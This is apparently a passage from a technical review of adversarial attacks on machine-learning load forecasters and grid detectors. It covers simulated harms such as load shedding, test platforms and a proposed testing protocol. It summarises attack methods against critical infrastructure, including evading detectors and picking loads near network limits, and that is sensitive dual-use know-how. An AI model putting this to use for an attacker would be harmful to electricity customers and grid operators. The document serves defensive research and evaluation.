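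The test used 30 days of logs from a simulated power grid, with 18 attack windows and 180 normal ones. After seeing examples from another simulated network, the agent found 14 of the 18 attacks (78%) and raised five false alerts. Fixed rules found 11 attacks and raised eight false alerts. With only 18 attacks, the agent's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 52% to 94%.

The agent found all seven attacks that used malicious control commands, but only two of the four in which an intruder altered measurements to mislead the control centre. If its false alerts continued at the same rate, they would total about 61 a year, so on a grid with one attack a year, almost every alert would be false.

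None of the simulated attackers tried to deceive the agent. When Shi and colleagues cut a quarter of the log text, detection fell to 66.7%. An intruder with edit access to the logs could choose which entries to remove.

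## Simulations of the consequences for grid operation

An altered forecast that escapes detection affects customers only through the decisions operators base on it, so researchers have to simulate those decisions as well as the forecast to estimate the harm.

### Why forecast error is a poor measure of harm

Suppose an operator has two generators of 100 MW each and switches on the second only when the forecast is above 100 MW.

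| Forecast | True demand | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 MW | 95 MW | 35 MW | One generator runs and is enough |
| 98 MW | 105 MW | 7 MW | One generator runs, and 5 MW of demand goes without supply |
| 104 MW | 97 MW | 7 MW | The second generator runs for nothing |

The largest error does no harm, but the 7 MW underforecast causes a shortage and the 7 MW overforecast wastes money. Timing matters because demand comes close to a generator's limit only at certain hours. Spare capacity also matters, since a few megawatts of reserve would have covered the shortage. Chen and colleagues use a similar two-generator example to show another kind of failure. If the forecast flattens a steep rise in demand, the running generators may have enough capacity but be unable to raise their output fast enough.

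Most simulations of harm follow the same design:

1. The attacker alters the inputs, and the forecaster produces a false forecast.
2. A planning model uses this forecast to decide which generators will run or which customers to reconnect.
3. A second model keeps those decisions, replaces the forecast with true demand and adjusts whatever can still change.
4. The researcher counts the extra cost, the broken limits and the demand left without supply.

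The result depends heavily on what the second model is allowed to adjust. The test in which an attack on the state estimator caused unnecessary tap changes had the same structure, but with a voltage controller instead of the planner.

### Swiss demand and a day-ahead schedule

The attacks with false temperatures by Chen and colleagues continue into a simulation of this kind. The planning model, known as unit commitment, decides a day ahead which generators to switch on. It minimises

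C(p) + S(u), with Σ_g p_g,t = L̂ₜ for every hour t.

Here p_g,t is the output of generator g, u records which generators are on, C is the running cost, S is the cost of starting and stopping, and L̂ₜ is the demand forecast. Each generator has a minimum and maximum output, a limit on how fast its output can change, and a minimum time it must stay on or off. The next day, u stays fixed and the true demand Lₜ replaces L̂ₜ. If the running generators cannot meet the true demand, the simulation disconnects some customers (load shedding).

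The first version has seven generators with a total capacity of 11,900 MW and no power lines. The operator keeps a reserve of 3% of the forecast, or 240 MW when the forecast is 8,000 MW. Even the 1°F attack shifted some hourly forecasts by more than 500 MW, which could exceed this reserve. A change of 5°F shifted some by more than 1,200 MW.

In this simulation, Chen and colleagues lowered the load forecasts for ten weeks by changing the temperature inputs by up to 4°F. The operator had to shed load on 27 to 31% of test days. In one example, the operator left a 1,500 MW generator off because of the false forecast. On 86 to 90% of days, the scheduled generators were too slow to follow demand. Chen and colleagues don't report how often this happened with clean forecasts, so some of these failures might have occurred without an attack.

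Raising the forecast increased operating costs instead. On some days, the increase was 17 to 21% of a normal day's cost, or four to five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000.

A second version, in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), adds power lines. It uses the same recorded Swiss demand on simulated transmission systems with 14 and 118 buses. The attacker can query the forecaster but does not know its weights, and can alter the forecasts for only some loads. An attacker who also knows the network finds generators and lines near their limits and picks a load close to them. The attacker then computes the highest and lowest forecasts that the temperature limit allows for that load and uses the one more likely to change the schedule.

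With clean forecasts, the 14-bus system never shed load. It shed load on more than 100 of 122 test days when an attacker knew the network and could change temperatures by 5°F. Altering the forecast for a single load was enough on more than 40 days. An attacker who did not know the network and chose loads at random had to alter the forecasts for more loads to have the same effect. In a one-day example on the 118-bus system, altering a small share of the forecasts led the operator to switch off several generators. Some lines were then overloaded and some customers lost supply.

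Both systems had more than 1.5 times the capacity needed for the yearly peak. The shortages arose because the second model could use only generators that the operator had switched on the day before.

### Which hours are expensive

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility*, assumed the opposite. In their simulation of Texas, other power stations can always make up for a forecast that is too low, at the price of the most expensive station in use. When a forecast is too high, the surplus is wasted, so attacks in the simulation raise costs but never cause a shortage.

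The simulations used recorded demand from 2012, scaled-up wind and solar data, and no line limits. The attacker knew the forecasting model and could change each past load and temperature value by up to a set percentage. With a 5% limit, the attack raised the quarterly cost of generation by 17%, or by 23% when wind supplied more than 40% of the energy.

The effect differed greatly between hours. Under a 3% attack, the cost barely changed in most hours and fell in some. The most expensive hours were mainly between 11:00 and 19:00, when demand was high and costly power stations were already running. An attacker who altered only those hours could probably cause most of the harm with far fewer changes and a much smaller average forecast error.

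### Restoring a feeder after a blackout

Chao and colleagues simulated a distribution network, where margins are much smaller than in a national system. In their simulation, the operator responds to a blackout by dividing a modified 123-bus feeder into four self-supplying microgrids and reconnecting their loads in up to four stages. One grid-forming inverter in each microgrid sets the voltage and frequency and balances supply with demand. The other inverters are grid-following and deliver a fixed output set in the restoration plan.

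The forecaster receives 72 hours of data, including four weather variables, so there are 288 weather entries that an attacker could change. The attack is a sparse form of the basic iterative method:

Xₖ = Clip(Xₖ₋₁ + α · sign(G) ⊙ M).

G holds the slope of the forecasting error with respect to each entry, and α is the step size. M is 1 at the n weather entries with the steepest slopes and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. In the black-box version, the attacker estimates the slopes from queries. Because each step reselects the n entries and keeps the earlier changes, the final input can contain more than n altered entries.

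Choosing well which entries to alter made a large difference. With n = 12, the sparse attack increased the forecasting error more than projected gradient descent did when it altered all 72 values of one preselected weather variable. This held for both forecasting models and all seven types of building load tested.

The planning model chooses the order of reconnection and the inverter outputs to maximise

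Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢₜ Lᵢₜ,

where wᵢ is the priority of load i, Lᵢₜ is its forecast demand, and xᵢₜ is 1 if it has supply at stage t and 0 if not. Supply must equal demand at every bus and on every phase. The forecasts for seven buses come from the attacked model.

Chao and colleagues then check every stage of the plan against the true loads. The grid-following inverters keep their planned outputs. At the first stage, the grid-forming inverter can produce any amount up to its maximum. From the second stage on, its output P on each phase may change only by a limited step,

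−Mₛ ≤ Pₛ − Pₛ₋₁ ≤ Mₛ,

because a larger jump could upset the frequency. The limit Mₛ depends on how far the frequency would fall. The check also covers line flows and voltages. If no set of outputs meets all the conditions, the stage fails.

Microgrid 4 failed at the second stage after the attacker altered four weather entries, and about 81% of its load went unrestored. Microgrids 2 and 3 needed six and eight altered entries and failed at the third stage. Microgrid 1 never failed. To compare the microgrids, Chao and colleagues define an impact index, which is the share of load left unrestored divided by the smallest number of altered entries that causes a failure. For microgrid 4 it is about 0.81/4, or 0.2. The index does not account for how much each entry has to change.

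The loads in their example show how little separated success from failure.

| Microgrid and stage | Planned load | True load | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first stage | 631 kW | 634 kW | 0.5% | Supplied |
| 4, first stage | 648 kW | 669 kW | 3.1% | Supplied |
| 4, second stage | 2,822 kW | 2,844 kW | 0.8% | Failed |
| 2, third stage | 3,004 kW | 3,013 kW | 0.3% | Failed |
| 3, third stage | 1,469 kW | 1,475 kW | 0.4% | Failed |

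The smallest percentage gap caused a failure even though the largest did no harm. In microgrid 4, the gap was 21 kW at the first stage and 22 kW at the second, but the ramping limit applied only at the second. The outcome therefore depended as much on the ramping limit as on the attack. At the second stage, the grid-forming inverter was producing about 659 kW, less than half of its 1,500 kW rating. The grid-following inverters were fixed at about 2,184 kW, so total supply was only about 1 kW short.

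An error of this size can occur without an attack. The check uses the forecast from unaltered data as the "true" load, and Chao and colleagues assume that this forecast is accurate. Real forecasts are less accurate. Even for the whole of Switzerland, the forecast error on unaltered data was at least 1.5%, about twice the gap that stopped microgrid 4.

The surge in demand after reconnection also adds uncertainty. For homes in the morning, the model uses an overshoot of 1.33, so demand at the moment of reconnection is 2.33 times normal. If the real overshoot were 1.35, demand would be 0.9% higher than modeled. With errors like this, a plan with so little margin would often fail even without an attack.

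The all-or-nothing check also makes the failure look worse. An operator who was 1 kW short could leave one building disconnected and restore the rest. In microgrid 4, far less than 81% of the load might then go without supply.

### False prices and factory schedules

Customers also act on forecasts. In demand response, a factory shifts its consumption to hours when it expects electricity to be cheap. Kortmann and Cramer simulated such factories using recorded German market data from 2023 and 2024. Their white-box attacker alters the demand, wind, solar and past price data that a neural network uses to predict the next day's prices. The factory then schedules its consumption using the false forecast but pays the actual prices.

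They compared an untargeted attack with a "mirror" attack, which pulls the price forecast towards an upside-down and exaggerated version of itself,

ŷₜ = μ − 3(yₜ − μ),

where yₜ is the original forecast for hour t and μ is its average over the day. The aim is to make the factory buy power at the most expensive hours.

The untargeted attack caused two to three times as much forecast error but cost the factory less. It often shifted the whole day's prices up or down together. If the factory has to use a fixed amount of energy in a day, adding c to every price changes the expected cost of a schedule from Σ yₜpₜ to

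Σ (yₜ + c)pₜ = Σ yₜpₜ + c · Σ pₜ,

where pₜ is the energy used in hour t. The last term is the same for every schedule, so the cheapest one stays the cheapest. For example, if the true prices in two hours are €50 and €60, forecasts of €80 and €90 are wrong by €30 each but still identify the cheaper hour. Forecasts of €56 and €54 are wrong by only €6 each, yet they send the factory to the more expensive hour.

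Kortmann and Cramer judged from plots that a person would find it hard to notice changes of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation. Within that limit, demand response kept at least about 90% of its savings over running at a constant rate. They also modelled four industrial processes for November 2024. The table shows the savings without an attack and the extra costs under the mirror attack.

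| Process | Savings without attack | Extra cost, hard-to-notice changes | Extra cost, changes five times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

Only the aluminium plant would have done better by ignoring prices, and only under the large changes. The mirror attack did less harm to a flexible example process in summer, when plentiful solar power gives prices a daily pattern that is hard to reverse. In winter, the large changes removed almost all the savings.

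The 90% figure is not a guarantee, because the mirror attack is a rule of thumb rather than a search for the most expensive schedule. Kortmann and Cramer recommend building the factory's scheduling problem into the attack, which could cause larger losses. They simulated the factory's bill but not the grid. If many factories on one feeder responded to the same false price, their combined demand could overload the feeder even if each factory lost little money.

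### Attacks on wind and solar forecasts that aim at cost

Other generators have to supply whatever demand wind and solar power do not meet. A wind forecast that is too high therefore has the same effect as a load forecast that is too low. *On Vulnerability of Renewable Energy Forecasting* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) simulates a 30-bus transmission system in which an attacker alters online weather forecasts before they reach the operator's forecasting model.

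This attacker falsifies weather data to maximise the operational consequences, which the review *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) describes as economic cost and carbon emissions. The search alternates between small steps that increase the harm and corrections that keep the false weather data within its limits. It finds a near-optimal attack, so a better search might find a more harmful one.

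In *Assessment of spatiotemporally coordinated cyberattacks on renewable energy forecasting*, Ruan, Yang and colleagues extended the attack to several sites and periods on a simulated 39-bus transmission system. They tested an attacker who knows the forecasting models and one who trains surrogate models, and they varied the share of renewable power.

Coordinated errors at separate sites add up, unlike independent errors, such as those from random input changes, which mostly cancel out. On a distribution feeder, a single false cloud forecast could shift the predicted output of all the solar sites at once.

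Both studies report heavy economic losses and, at worst, collapse of the power system. The losses arise through the same mechanism as in the Swiss and Texan simulations. The finding of collapse is harder to apply to a real grid, because it depends on which emergency actions the simulation allows.

### Reserves, cautious schedules and storage

The simplest remedy is to keep more generation in reserve. Its value depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose 1 kW of reserve costs 2 cents an hour and each kilowatt-hour of lost supply costs customers $5. If the reserve is needed only during attacks, it pays for itself when attacks affect more than 0.4% of hours (0.02/5), or about 35 hours a year. During a restoration, a shortage can stop all the later stages, so extra reserve is worth having even if attacks are much rarer.

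Reserve capacity also has to respond in time. Microgrid 4 failed even though its grid-forming inverter had more than 800 kW of unused capacity. Chao and colleagues suggest giving grid-following inverters a larger share of the load in the early stages, so that the grid-forming inverter has more room to adjust later.

They also recommend chance-constrained planning, which accepts a plan only if it would work with a chosen probability, such as 95%, given the uncertainty in demand. This protects well against ordinary errors, but an attacker can choose an error from the remaining 5%, and a planner who estimates the uncertainty from past forecasts will not have allowed for that. A verified bound on the forecaster's worst error would be a better basis for the margin, if the operator can compute one and afford the reserve.

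Storage can absorb the surplus when a forecast is too high and cover the shortage when it is too low. In the Texas simulation, Li, Wang and colleagues added a battery that could hold about a fifth of the energy used in the peak hour. It removed most of the extra cost of the attack, although they did not count the cost of the battery. The battery helped most when the forecast alternated between too high and too low, and less when the error kept the same sign for so long that the battery filled up or ran out. An attacker who knew about the battery could therefore hold the forecast too low until the battery was empty.

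Mazaheri Khamaneh and Wu (2024), in *Robust Optimal Power Flow Against Adversarial Attacks*, include both the attack and the response in the planning problem:

min over x, max over y, min over z of ℓ(x, y, z).

The operator chooses the generator outputs, the attacker chooses the most harmful action, and the operator responds with battery storage. A loss function measures the harm by combining cost with violations of voltage and line limits. The test used a simulated 33-node distribution network with seven local generators and six batteries. The attacker knew the state of the network and fully or partly disabled some of the generators, but did not alter any forecast. The voltage at one node fell to 45% of nominal. When the batteries responded, the voltages shown returned to between 90% and 110% of nominal.

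The experiment tests the batteries more than the schedule. Mazaheri Khamaneh and Wu solve the three stages in order, so they choose the generator outputs that minimize cost in normal operation before considering the attack. A fully cautious schedule would cost more in normal operation but make the worst attack less harmful. They also calculate voltages with linear equations, which become inaccurate when the voltage falls to half its normal value.

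The same three-level problem could handle false forecasts if y stood for the forecast error instead of the lost generators. The solver would then look for the schedule that leaves storage best able to correct the worst error within the attacker's budget.

### What the simulations leave out

In the Swiss simulations, the operator cannot revise the schedule. In practice, operators receive new forecasts during the day and can compare the predicted temperature with the measured one. They can also start fast generators or buy power from neighbouring systems. An attacker would have to keep falsifying the new data until it was too late for these measures. Chen and colleagues argue that the altered temperatures look normal, which makes early discovery less likely, but an operator could still notice that demand was 1,000 MW above the forecast.

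A correction would also have helped in the restoration study. After the first stage, the meters in microgrid 4 would have measured demand 21 kW above the forecast. This excess probably made up most of the 22 kW gap at the second stage, since the total includes the loads already connected. Updating the plan could have reduced the gap to about 1 kW, though even 1 kW might have been too much without any margin.

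The simulation also omits protection devices. These would normally disconnect equipment at 45% of nominal voltage, so the simulated voltage would not persist. The disconnections could limit the damage or spread the outage by removing generators that were still working.

Other omissions make the harm look smaller. The seven-generator Swiss model and the Texas model leave out power lines, so they cannot show line overloads. The restoration check looks for one workable set of outputs at each stage. It does not simulate the seconds after reconnection, when a swing in voltage or frequency could shut down the whole microgrid.

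## Test platforms, from simulated feeders to real hardware

More realistic test platforms can fill some of these gaps. Platforms range from a file of recorded readings to an energised grid with real equipment, but researchers can practically test fewer seasons, networks and attacks on platforms with more real equipment.

### A simulated feeder in DeepForge

In a 2019 study, Zhou and colleagues at Vanderbilt University simulated a distribution feeder in GridLAB-D, using a published model of a typical US feeder in a moderately populated area. The model has 109 commercial and residential loads, including air conditioners, water heaters and pool pumps, which respond to the weather and to prices. The simulation covered June to August.

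The simulated readings are the input to DeepForge, an open-source web environment for machine-learning experiments. A user builds a pipeline by connecting reusable operations, such as fetching data, training a model or computing an attack. DeepForge keeps every version of the models and data, so other researchers can repeat a run or swap models. Zhou and colleagues built ten pipelines to train a predictor and an anomaly detector, attack both and score the result.

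The predictor forecasts the next hour's load from the last 24 hours of meter readings and temperatures. The detector is an autoencoder that checks each meter separately. Each meter's threshold is the largest reconstruction error in its training data, so a single unusual period in training permanently raises the threshold and makes the detector less sensitive to anomalies at that meter.

The attacker has white-box access to both models and can alter 30% of the meters (32 of the 109) by up to 20% each. Each round of the attack has four steps:

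1. Compute how steeply the predictor's error rises with each reading.
2. Select the most influential meters and move their readings slightly in the direction that raises the error.
3. Run the detector on the result and note which meters it flags.
4. Undo the move, then repeat it without the flagged meters.

A reading that rises in every one of K rounds grows from u to u(1 + s)ᴷ. To reach the limit D in the last round, the step has to be

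s = (1 + D)^(1/K) − 1,

which is 0.9% for D = 20% and K = 20. Zhou and colleagues used 20 steps of about 1%. Small steps let the attacker stop altering a meter just before the detector would flag it.

The table shows the mean squared error of the forecast.

| Attack | No detector | Flagged meters removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1255 | 0.1287 |
| Single step | 0.5375 | 0.5322 |
| Iterative, in either direction | 0.7801 | 0.7606 |
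| Iterative, forecast pushed down | 0.4785 | 0.4913 |
| Iterative, forecast pushed up | 1.025 | 0.9899 |

An attacker who can push the forecast up or down should do at least as much damage as one who can only push it up. The two-way attack reached only 0.78, so its search did not find the worst case.

When Zhou and colleagues added 20% Gaussian noise to 30% of the meters, the detector missed only 2% of the noisy meters. Under the attack, it missed 98% of the 32 altered meters, catching fewer than one on average. Removing flagged meters by setting their readings to zero therefore barely helped.

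The noise may have been easier to detect partly because of its size. If 20% was its standard deviation, about a third of the noisy readings changed by more than the attacker's limit allows. The study did not test whether an attacker could exploit the removal rule by making the detector flag unaltered meters, so that the operator replaces correct readings with zeros.

### How large the forecast errors were

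Zhou and colleagues report the mean squared error in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit of electrical load, but the correct unit is MVA squared. The square root of 0.1255 gives an error of 0.35 MVA, which is poor for a feeder whose plotted load never exceeds 1.2 MVA. For the upward attack, the same calculation gives 1.01 MVA, close to that limit.

A companion study suggests that the true errors were smaller. *Online Testbed for Evaluating Vulnerability of Deep Learning Based Power Grid Load Forecasters* (Neema, Volgyesi and colleagues, 2020) used a matching dataset with 109 loads and 90 days of hourly readings. It reports a mean squared error of 12.218 for a predictor that always outputs the average load. On loads between 0 and 1.2 MVA, that error could not exceed 1.44, so the researchers probably scored their models on rescaled loads.

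If both studies used the same scale, dividing the typical error by the load's standard deviation of 12.218 gives about 10% without an attack and 29% under the upward attack. The error nearly triples, but the forecast still follows the load. Without knowing the scale, readers cannot tell whether the error exceeds the 6% shift that the same alterations would cause in a simple sum of equal meters.

The experiment has other limits. The test data come from the same simulated summer as the training data, and the detector is fixed while the attacker knows its thresholds. The dataset is also static, so the false forecasts were never fed back into the simulation. This feedback could matter because a utility might set prices from the forecast, and customers in GridLAB-D can respond to prices. Neema and colleagues still moved data from the grid simulator to the learning software by hand, but were working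 on an automatic connection.

### More altered meters, and a repair that uses feedback

Zhou, Canady and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Power Grid Load Predictions*, varied the number of altered meters on the same feeder. With no meters altered, the error was again 0.126. It rose to 0.17 with 10% altered, 0.31 with 20%, 0.54 with 30%, 0.92 with 40% and 1.33 with 50%.

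The increase in squared error is roughly proportional to the square of the share of altered meters. The forecast therefore shifts roughly in proportion to the number of meters the attacker controls, and there is no threshold in these figures below which an attack has no effect. With 30% of meters altered, the error was 0.54, compared with 0.78 in the 2019 study, which had the same clean error and budget but a predictor with larger final layers. Differences this large are a good reason to publish exact settings.

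The follow-up study also tested a repair method that repeatedly leaves out random readings, reconstructs the rest with the autoencoder and replaces readings that look suspicious. Three versions with different sensitivities run in parallel. After each hour, the method gives more weight to the version whose last forecast was closest to the actual load.

With 40% of meters altered, the best settings reduced the error from 0.92 to 0.27, while poor settings left it at 0.99, slightly worse than no repair. The attacker knew the predictor and the original detector, but did not optimise against the repair. For its feedback, the method also needs an independent measurement of the actual load at the substation. If the utility calculates the load by adding up the same meters, the attacker can falsify the feedback too.

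### Replaying recorded data

Recorded data is easy to replay once a researcher has it, and it includes errors that simulations tend to omit. *INTARG* (2026) describes attacks on forecasts of household consumption, using recorded data that includes 25 houses around Austin, Texas. The test compares altering only selected time steps with altering every step, and measures both the forecast error and how well a detector recognises the altered inputs. The forecast error is measured only at the altered steps, so a utility would also need to know how many steps were altered.

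Recorded data are harder to use for state estimation because nobody knows the true voltage at every node. In *A Multi-Stage Linear Programming Framework for Three-Phase State Estimation*, Banaei, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested their estimator on data from a real 50-node low-voltage feeder in Denmark. They gave it voltages from six meters and kept three others back to check its results. The estimator is a conventional optimisation method, and the study includes no attack.

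The root-mean-square error at the three withheld meters was 0.842 volts on one day in October 2025, or about 0.4% of the nominal 230 volts. On a day in November, the largest error was 7.6 volts, or 3.3%. The stacked estimator that Afrin and Ardakanian attacked had an error of 0.003% on unattacked data in simulation. The networks and methods differ, but the more than hundredfold gap suggests that simulated data make estimators look much more accurate than they would be on a real feeder.

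Withholding meters would work equally well in an attack test. A researcher could alter the readings that enter the estimator and compare its output with the withheld readings, but this would miss errors at nodes without meters. Replaying recorded data also cannot show how the grid would have responded to a wrong estimate, because the recorded voltages do not change when a controller makes a different decision.

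### Simulating the grid and its communications together

A grid simulator such as GridLAB-D computes voltages but does not model the communication network that carries the readings. Joint simulation connects it to a second program that models this network. SURE, an earlier platform from the Vanderbilt group, combined models and simulators to evaluate the security and resilience of such systems.

HELICS is a framework for connecting simulators that different teams wrote for different purposes. A central program, the broker, keeps the simulators synchronised on a common clock. It delivers the values they exchange, such as voltages and commands, before moving the simulation to the next time step.

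*Co-Simulation Framework For Network Attack Generation and Monitoring* (Bel, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes NATIG, a platform that uses HELICS to connect GridLAB-D with ns-3, a communications simulator. NATIG models the 123-bus distribution feeder as three microgrids. A control centre requests measurements every four seconds, and a simulated attacker on the communications path can change the measurements or commands. Bel and colleagues found that grid-forming and grid-following inverters behaved differently under attack.

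Joint simulation of the grid and its communications network can show whether an attack is fast enough to work. Liu and Shu's search for a harmful alteration took up to three seconds on an ordinary computer. In a four-second cycle, a search that long would leave about one second for everything else, including network delays. Experiments on stored data set no time limit for the attacker. According to *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* (2025), earlier studies of attacks that manipulate demand left out the communications network.

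NATIG needs no special hardware, and its developers distribute it as a ready-made software package. Most of the effort goes into building and checking the model. Physical platforms cost much more, and *Auto-SGCR* (2025) describes access to them as highly limited. But a joint simulation contains only the delays and faults its developers included, so it can miss the quirks of a particular manufacturer's device.

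### Real devices connected to a simulated grid

Hardware-in-the-loop tests use a simulated grid because trying experimental equipment on the real one would be too risky (*Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*, 2026).

*ROAM* (2026) describes such a test on a simulated 118-bus transmission system. The defence repeatedly changes the identities under which phasor measurement units report, so that an attacker cannot rely on them. A trained model set how much to change them every three seconds while an attack falsified data from several units. The hardware added device scheduling, irregular delays and live network traffic, which the training simulation lacked. However, only one of the 19 phasor units was real, so the test provides little evidence of how instruments differ from one another.

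Other tests use more physical equipment or examine faster effects. *An Advanced Cyber-Physical System Security Testbed for Substation Automation* (2025) connects a real-time simulator to commercial substation devices and measures how quickly circuit breakers operate under attack. *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (2026) examines optimised measurement attacks on a simulated 39-bus transmission system, in tests lasting up to 20 seconds.

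Hardware-in-the-loop tests must run in real time, which limits how many cases they can cover. In an hour, a state estimator that produces a result every second yields 3,600 test cases, while an hourly load forecaster yields one. Testing the forecaster over a winter would occupy the equipment all winter, so this method suits state estimators and controllers much better. For a forecaster, it makes more sense to find the damaging inputs in a faster simulation and run only those hours on the hardware.

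### A laboratory feeder with real power flows

A laboratory can also build part of a grid with real hardware. In *Data4Cyber*, Sen, Bader and colleagues (2026) used a distribution feeder with real cables, a 36 kVA solar inverter, a 15 kVA battery system and two controllable 20 kW loads. They recorded one normal run and six types of attack, in 30-minute runs. The attacks falsified measurements, commands or electricity prices.

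The price attack resembles an attack on a forecast because it changes a decision without changing any electrical measurement. The controller sets the battery's power to

P = α·P_price + (1 − α)·P_self,

where P_price is the power that the price calls for, P_self is the power that would make the best use of local solar energy, and α sets the balance. Suppose there are 4 kW of surplus solar power, so P_self is 4 kW of charging. A false high price might call for 4 kW of discharging. With α = 0.5 the battery then does nothing, and the surplus flows into the grid. Every meter reading is correct, and every command follows the controller's rules.

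Sen and colleagues tested twelve detectors on the recordings, and none worked well. The best compromise, a detector that models the physical process, detected 52% of the attacked seconds and raised false alarms in 11% of the normal ones, or about 400 an hour. Detectors trained on labelled attacks had false alarm rates of 48 to 99%.

The five detectors trained on labelled attacks had F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.81, which are worse than they look. Their published precision and false alarm rates imply that about 76% of the test samples were attacks, so a detector that flagged every sample would have scored 0.86. Any test of a detector should include this comparison.

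A laboratory feeder shows how real inverters and batteries respond, but each run takes time and equipment. A 30-minute run captures no seasonal change and little of the daily cycle, so it suits tests of control and detection better than tests of day-ahead forecasts.

### Exercises on energised grids

Few grid operators would allow simulated attacks on their live systems, according to *Does practice make perfect?*, from Idaho National Laboratory. The closest substitute is an isolated grid. Huffman (2026), in *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island*, describes Liberty Eclipse, an annual US exercise on an island off New York. More than 300 people attended the latest five-day exercise. Utility teams ran energised substations while specialists attacked them, causing power fluctuations and stress on equipment.

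Idaho National Laboratory's *Critical Infrastructure Test Range Complex (CITRC)* (2026) describes a permanent alternative on an 890-square-mile desert site. A utility supplies the test grid. Staff can rearrange the grid and create real electrical faults on it in summer and winter conditions.

These sites can reveal failures that involve people, procedures and equipment together. Liberty Eclipse trains teams and tests their tools but does not measure the accuracy of prediction models. A load forecaster would be hard to test there because the island grid has no ordinary customers whose habits a model could have learned.

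A utility could safely test a model on its own feeder by running a second copy that controls nothing. It would feed this second model an altered duplicate of the live readings and compare the output with that of the model in use. This would measure the error under current conditions. To find the effect on voltages or supply, the utility would still have to put the second model's output into a simulation.

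### A minimum test protocol

A result from any of these platforms is easier to interpret if the test follows a few rules:

1. State what the attacker can read, alter and query, and what the attacker knows about the model and its defences.
2. Limit each alteration to values that the instruments and the network could produce.
3. Test random and optimised alterations of the same size.
4. Let the attacker optimise against the complete system, including any detector and repair step.
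5. Use test data from later seasons and from network layouts that were absent from training.
6. Report the model's error in physical units, the false alarm rate and the effect on the grid.

*QSTAformer* (2025), a study of voltage stability, is a useful starting point for setting physical limits on simulated attacks. It defines two levels of attacker access and keeps changes to readings within the normal error range of phasor measurement units. A second test should go beyond that range and allow any set of readings that a possible state of the network would produce.

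Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, tested an attack detector against altered readings on a simulated 14-bus transmission system. They computed every altered reading from a linear model of the network to keep the readings physically possible. The attack still reduced the detector's F1 score, averaged over the classes of data, from 0.97 to 0.33.

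Researchers can reuse Song and Wang's templates for random alterations of load histories. They should then test optimised attacks of varying strength. In a separate test on recorded data, Hoque and colleagues found that an attacker who queried the detector and adapted to its outputs reduced the score to 0.67. An attacker who could also alter the features describing network traffic reduced it to 0.34. Both attacks ignored physical limits, so they are stress tests rather than realistic alterations.

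The speed of an attack also affects whether it is detected. On a simulated 118-bus transmission system, Hoque and colleagues moved the false state gradually away from the true one. At 0.02 degrees per step, a detector of sudden changes caught 14% of the attacks. A detector that measures the distance from normal states caught 48%, and it caught every attack at 0.05 degrees per step or faster. They set both detectors to a target of 5% false alarms, since otherwise the less strict one could appear better by raising more alarms.

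The choice of test period can change which model scores highest. Hoque and colleagues divided recorded measurements and network traffic into half-second windows. Shuffling the windows before splitting them into training and test sets puts near-copies of the test data in the training data. The main detector scored 0.96 with shuffling, 0.88 on average when all test data came later than the training data, and 0.80 on the final quarter alone. A neural network that used several consecutive windows had the highest score with shuffling, 0.99, but scored 0.87 when tested on later data, below two simpler models.

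The recordings lasted only minutes, so these drops do not include the effect of a new season. Each type of attack also came from a separate recording, so a detector could learn to recognise the recording session instead of the attack. Splitting the data by time would not reveal this. Test data should contain normal operation and several attacks within the same session.

Estimators can be tested separately on new network layouts. Za'ter and Hodge adapted their voltage estimator to a substation that was not in its original training data. However, they assumed that the operator always knows the current layout, and they name unreported switching as a limitation. A stricter test would open or close a switch without updating the layout the estimator uses, both with and without an attack.

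Researchers also need to measure the effect on the grid separately, because a gap of less than 1% was enough to stop a microgrid's recovery in the restoration study by Chao and colleagues.

The Vanderbilt experiment already meets part of this protocol by specifying the attacker's access, limiting the change at each meter and optimising the attack against the detector. It lacks forecast error under random noise, winter data, a second layout and any measure of the effect on the grid. GridLAB-D could supply all of these with little extra work, and it is cheaper to find a weakness at this stage than after installation.

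### Public data and what they leave out

Researchers can now obtain several relevant datasets without an agreement with a utility.

| Dataset | Contents | Attacks | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeederBW | 200 low-voltage feeders in Germany, recorded every minute from 2023 to 2025 | None | No network layout |
| Data4Cyber | A laboratory distribution feeder, recorded every second | Six types | Runs of 30 minutes |
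| Sherlock | Three simulated power grids of realistic size | Several | No real equipment |

FeederBW, described in *Real-world energy data of 200 feeders from low-voltage grids* (Treutlein, Bothe and colleagues, 2026), is the best match for load forecasting. It includes weather data, records of new solar panels and heat pumps, and recommended training and test periods. The dataset excludes feeders with more than 10% of readings missing, so a utility's own data would be less complete. It is less useful for state estimation because all feeders from the same substation share one voltage measurement.

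*Sherlock* (2025) is a dataset for testing detectors, with network traffic and process data from normal operation and attacks. Initial tests of five detection methods on it showed that overlapping daily, seasonal and weather cycles make normal behaviour hard to define. Code and benchmarks are also available for Hoque and colleagues' work and for the 39-bus hardware tests.

Public data falls furthest short for state estimation in distribution networks. A good test needs voltages recorded at many points in a network, along with that network's layout. Treutlein and colleagues compared five earlier datasets of low-voltage grid measurements. The only one they describe as including the network layout covers a single substation in Slovenia, and they could not access it in September 2025.

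## Evidence from grids in operation

In experiments and simulations, researchers assume that a utility relies on a learned model and that an intruder tries to mislead the model. Evidence that utilities rely on learned models is much stronger for forecasting than for state estimation. The best-documented attacks on grids did not work by misleading a learned model.

### Which models utilities rely on

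Power system operators routinely forecast load, using methods that range from linear regression to neural networks. These methods have different weaknesses, so if a utility says only that it forecasts demand with "AI", outsiders cannot know which attack results apply. They would need to know the type of model, its inputs and whether anyone checks its output before acting on it.

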